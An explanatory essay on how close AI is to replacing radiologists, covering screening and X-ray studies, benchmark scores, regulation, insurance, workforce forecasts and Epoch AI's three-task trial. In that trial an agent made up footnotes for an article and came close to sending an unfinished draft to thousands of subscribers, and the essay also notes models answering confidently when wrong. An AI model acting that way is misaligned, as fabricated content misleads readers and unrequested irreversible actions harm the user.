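There is good evidence that AI can match or beat a single radiologist at reading mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* applied an AI system to past mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. The AI alone found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first radiologist to read each mammogram had found 7.54. The AI would have recalled 6.5% of the women, compared with the radiologist's 5.5%, which is between five and six extra recalls for each extra cancer. The radiologists recalled about seven women for every cancer they found, so the extra recalls would have been worthwhile by the radiologists' own standard. But the study used past mammograms, so the AI's decisions didn't affect anyone's treatment.

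AI may also be able to clear many normal chest X-rays by itself. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review published in January 2026, found that AI systems could handle 42.3% of chest X-rays on average without a radiologist, while detecting 97.8% of abnormal ones. The review gives detection rates of 53.6–95.5% for radiologists, depending on their experience and the disease. These rates are not directly comparable with the AI figure, because they come from different studies and because telling normal X-rays from abnormal ones is easier than identifying a particular disease.

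When AI has to find a wider range of problems, the results are mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review from November 2026, includes these comparisons:

| Test | AI alone | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share of abnormalities found on emergency chest X-rays | 64.4% | Emergency doctors 49.2%, an expert radiologist 83.9% |
| Accuracy on X-rays, checked against CT scans | 76% | A radiologist 90% |
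| Share of critical findings detected in a simulated reading study | 95.0% | Radiologists 84.4% |
| Accuracy in a study at several hospitals | About 92% | Radiologists using AI 97.6% |

The first row alone could support either a headline that AI beats doctors or one that doctors beat AI. The last row is the most relevant to replacement, because the radiologists in it also had AI.

Mousa explains that most radiology models look for one finding in one type of scan, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover a radiologist's ordinary day. Accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points when a model is used on scans from a new hospital. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, measured accuracy as the chance that AI gives a higher risk score to a mammogram with cancer than to one without. The average was 0.89, but the figure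 in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. A hospital therefore has to test a system on its own patients before relying on it.

General-purpose models don't have to be built for one finding at a time, and they have improved quickly. In September 2025, the best of them diagnosed about 30% of the 50 hard cases in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) reported 51% for the newest model, 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. By summer 2026, when a second version of the test came out with 200 cases, the best model's accuracy was close to the radiologists'.

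In the second version, the model must also state how sure it is. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists got 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Most of the remaining gap was therefore in knowing when not to answer.

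*ABRA* (2026) tested whether AI agents have more trouble with the images or with the software that radiologists use to view them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all the tasks that involved marking abnormalities on scans when the researchers supplied the findings, but only 2% when it had to find the abnormalities itself. GPT-5.4 fell from 98% to 3%. Newer models may do better, but a test that supplied the findings would have revealed almost none of these failures.

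Hospitals in Europe may already be able to let AI work alone on some scans. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, says a certificate issued in September allows Vara's AI system to report normal breast screens in 32 European countries without a radiologist's review. The US is more cautious about broader systems. Aidoc's First Read, which drafts whole reports from the images, was still investigational at the end of November, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

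### Liability, regulation and demand

American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and Mousa reports that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists counts 32% fewer consultants than the country needs, according to *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, a report from a company that sells radiology AI. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) describes the San Francisco Bay Area as about 600 imaging technologists short, but technologists take the scans, so their shortage is poor evidence about whether AI can read them.

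Regulation accounts for some of the demand for radiologists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a doctor to read the scan and sign the report unless it has approved the AI to work alone. To get that approval, a developer must show that the system rejects scans it can't handle. One of the few approved systems, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It may examine only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with this damage, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if glare or poor focus spoils the picture.

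Insurance is another obstacle. Mousa quotes standard contracts that cover only interpretations a licensed physician has reviewed. Insurers worry that one software fault could harm many patients at once, whereas a careless radiologist would harm fewer. The maker of IDx-DR solved this by agreeing to pay for damage caused by the system's errors when clinics use it as approved. If other developers did the same, hospitals could need fewer radiologists even if the AI had not improved.

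Demand for scans also grew when reading them became faster. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive on X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs because of the change to digital. In the US, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

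Langlotz expects something similar with AI. Langlotz estimates that AI will reduce radiologists' hours across all tasks by 33% in five years, with a range from 14% to 49%. The estimate is calculated by multiplying the effects of different AI applications on each task. For example, if AI clears half of all mammograms and makes the rest 20% quicker to report, 40% of the work remains (0.5 × 0.8). Many of the inputs are Langlotz's own judgments because nobody has measured the effects.

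Langlotz concludes that growth in the number of scans will probably more than make up for the 33%. The arithmetic makes this less certain. The number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, which is a growth of about 41% in five years. If all scans grew at that rate, radiologists' hours would change by a factor of:

1.41 × (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.95

Hours would therefore fall by about 5%. With a saving of only 14%, they would rise by 21%. The Harrison.Rad report quotes a much lower forecast for the US, in which imaging grows by at most 25% over the coming decades. Even with the full 25% growth, hours would fall by 16%. Langlotz has a better argument for expecting no job losses. Many hospitals won't adopt every tool within five years, so a 33% saving is probably too high. The existing shortage would also absorb a small fall.

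Gans finds the radiologists' success reassuring for other professions, because radiology looked so easy to automate. The argument would be stronger if other professions had the same protection. A company needs no licence or malpractice insurance to use code that AI wrote, so programmers could be worse off than radiologists even if AI were equally good at both jobs.

### Three claims about radiologists

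"AI is far from replacing radiologists" could mean any of these claims:

| | Reading one type of scan | Reporting most scans | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | AI alone finds fewer cancers on screening mammograms than a radiologist does | AI alone can't issue final reports for half of a general hospital's scans | The US will have at least 90% as many working radiologists as it has now |
| Human standard | The first reader in an ordinary screening service | The hospital's own radiologists | The current workforce |
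| Quality | AI clears healthy women correctly at a rate no more than 5 points lower | AI makes no more serious errors per 1,000 reports | Not applicable |
| Conditions | Same mammograms, with nobody correcting the AI | AI may choose which scans to pass to a radiologist | Laws and insurance may change |
| Unit | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Share of scans | Full-time radiologists |
| Date | December 2026, any AI system | December 2026, any AI system | December 2031 |
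| Result that would refute it | A large study in which AI finds at least as many | A hospital trial in which AI reaches half | A count below 90% |
| Verdict | False | Probably true | More likely than not |

The British study refutes the first claim, because the AI found more cancers than the first reader and stayed within the five-point limit. A critic could reasonably demand proof from current patients, but that would make it a different claim, for which there is less evidence. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that nobody has yet produced the evidence needed to let AI replace the radiologist in screening. The two findings are compatible, because a screening service also needs evidence about patients' health and about what happens when the system goes wrong.

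For the second claim, even Langlotz's five-year estimate is that AI will clear only 50% of mammograms, 40% of X-rays and 3% of other scans, so a hospital with a normal mix of scans would stay below half. The claim could fail much sooner at a clinic that takes only chest X-rays, because in one study of more than half a million of them, AI could handle 54.8% alone. The remaining gap is therefore mostly in CT, MRI and ultrasound, which is more useful to know than that AI is "far" from replacing radiologists.

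The third claim is a forecast, so evidence about accuracy can't settle it. Current hiring and the slow adoption of new tools support it. It would become doubtful if AI saved a third of radiologists' hours and imaging grew as slowly as in the lower US forecast. A change in either the hours saved or the growth of imaging over the next two years would be a reason to revise the verdict before 2031.

### Epoch AI's three-task trial

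Published studies cover only part of any job, but professionals can test AI on their own work. Anson Ho did this at Epoch AI in February 2026, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks and forecasting when AI would succeed.

| Task | Result | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a web page for an economic model with over 40 parameters | The page worked, but its predictions were wrong and features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
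| Write an article about supplied survey results | The article was still stiff and inaccurate after about 40 comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish an article on two websites | The agent copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho's trial includes most of what a checkable claim needs. The tasks are specific, the standard is whether Ho would use the result, and the AI worked alone except for two rounds of comments on the article. The forecasts are also precise enough to grade. If the three outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success by the end of 2026 is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 23%, and the chance of two or more is about 2%. Two successes would therefore be good evidence that Ho was too pessimistic.

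A trial like this is cheap compared with a benchmark. Ho estimates that timing the experts for GDPval alone would have cost about $700,000. The tasks also include the inconveniences of real work, such as a website that won't accept tables. Ho could see problems that a score wouldn't show, such as when the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the unfinished article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

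The trial is much weaker as a measurement. Ho chose the tasks, gave the instructions and judged the results, knowing that AI had produced them. Another researcher might be better at using AI or less fussy about prose. Each system had only one or a few attempts, so the failures are weak evidence of how often it would succeed. Ho's verdict also can't be compared with a lawyer's verdict on three legal tasks.

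Epoch AI's later trials, which used 11 tasks and written criteria, corrected some of these weaknesses but still depend on one organisation's judgment.

Ho suggests that people in other professions choose three tasks that take up much of their time and try the same thing. A radiologist could pick reading a difficult CT scan, answering a surgeon's question about an unclear report, and choosing an examination for a pregnant patient. The last two would give evidence about parts of the job that accuracy studies leave out.

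### Do precise claims favour what is easy to measure?

Ho compares relying on benchmarks to searching under a streetlight, because benchmarks measure the work that is easiest to score. Radiology has the same problem, with many studies of how accurately AI reads mammograms but none of how much time it saves in conversations between doctors. Asking for precise claims could make this worse if people talk about mammograms just because they have numbers for them. Hinton made a similar mistake when he judged the profession by its most measurable task.

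Precise numbers can mislead even about the task they measure. In trials in the 1990s, radiologists found more cancers on mammograms using an early kind of detection software. By 2010, US clinics were using such software on about 74% of mammograms. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics that had adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers. Mousa also cites a study of 27 mammogram readers whose accuracy on a test set had almost no relation to their accuracy with real patients.

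These cases are a good argument for stating the conditions of a test, one of the eight steps. The software helped in trials, and it was a mistake to assume that it would also help in clinics. Discovering this took precise measurements. Without counts of biopsies and cancers, radiologists who liked the software could have gone on recommending it.

Some abilities that seem to be matters of judgment also become measurable once someone thinks of a way to test them. For example, the second version of Radiology's Last Exam scores models on asking for help when they should. According to The Decoder, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at handing cases over to a person, but it was neither the most accurate model nor the leader on the main score.

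When some tasks haven't been tested, we can say so and still give a range. Suppose AI matches radiologists on tasks that take up 50% of their time, falls short on tasks that take up 20%, and hasn't been tested on the other 30%. Then it matches them on somewhere between 50% and 80% of the work. Leaving out the untested tasks would give 50/70, or 71%, which looks more exact but is only right if AI does as well on the untested tasks as on the tested ones.

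The objection is harder to answer when it is about how developers use the measurements. Ho expects AI to improve more slowly at writing than at programming, partly because companies find it hard to tell whether the writing has improved. Precise claims about measurable tasks could therefore lead developers to put even more effort into those tasks. An experienced radiologist's opinion that AI is bad at advising surgeons may be the best evidence available on that part of the job for some time. The opinion is more useful if the radiologist says which system gave the advice, when, and what was wrong with it.
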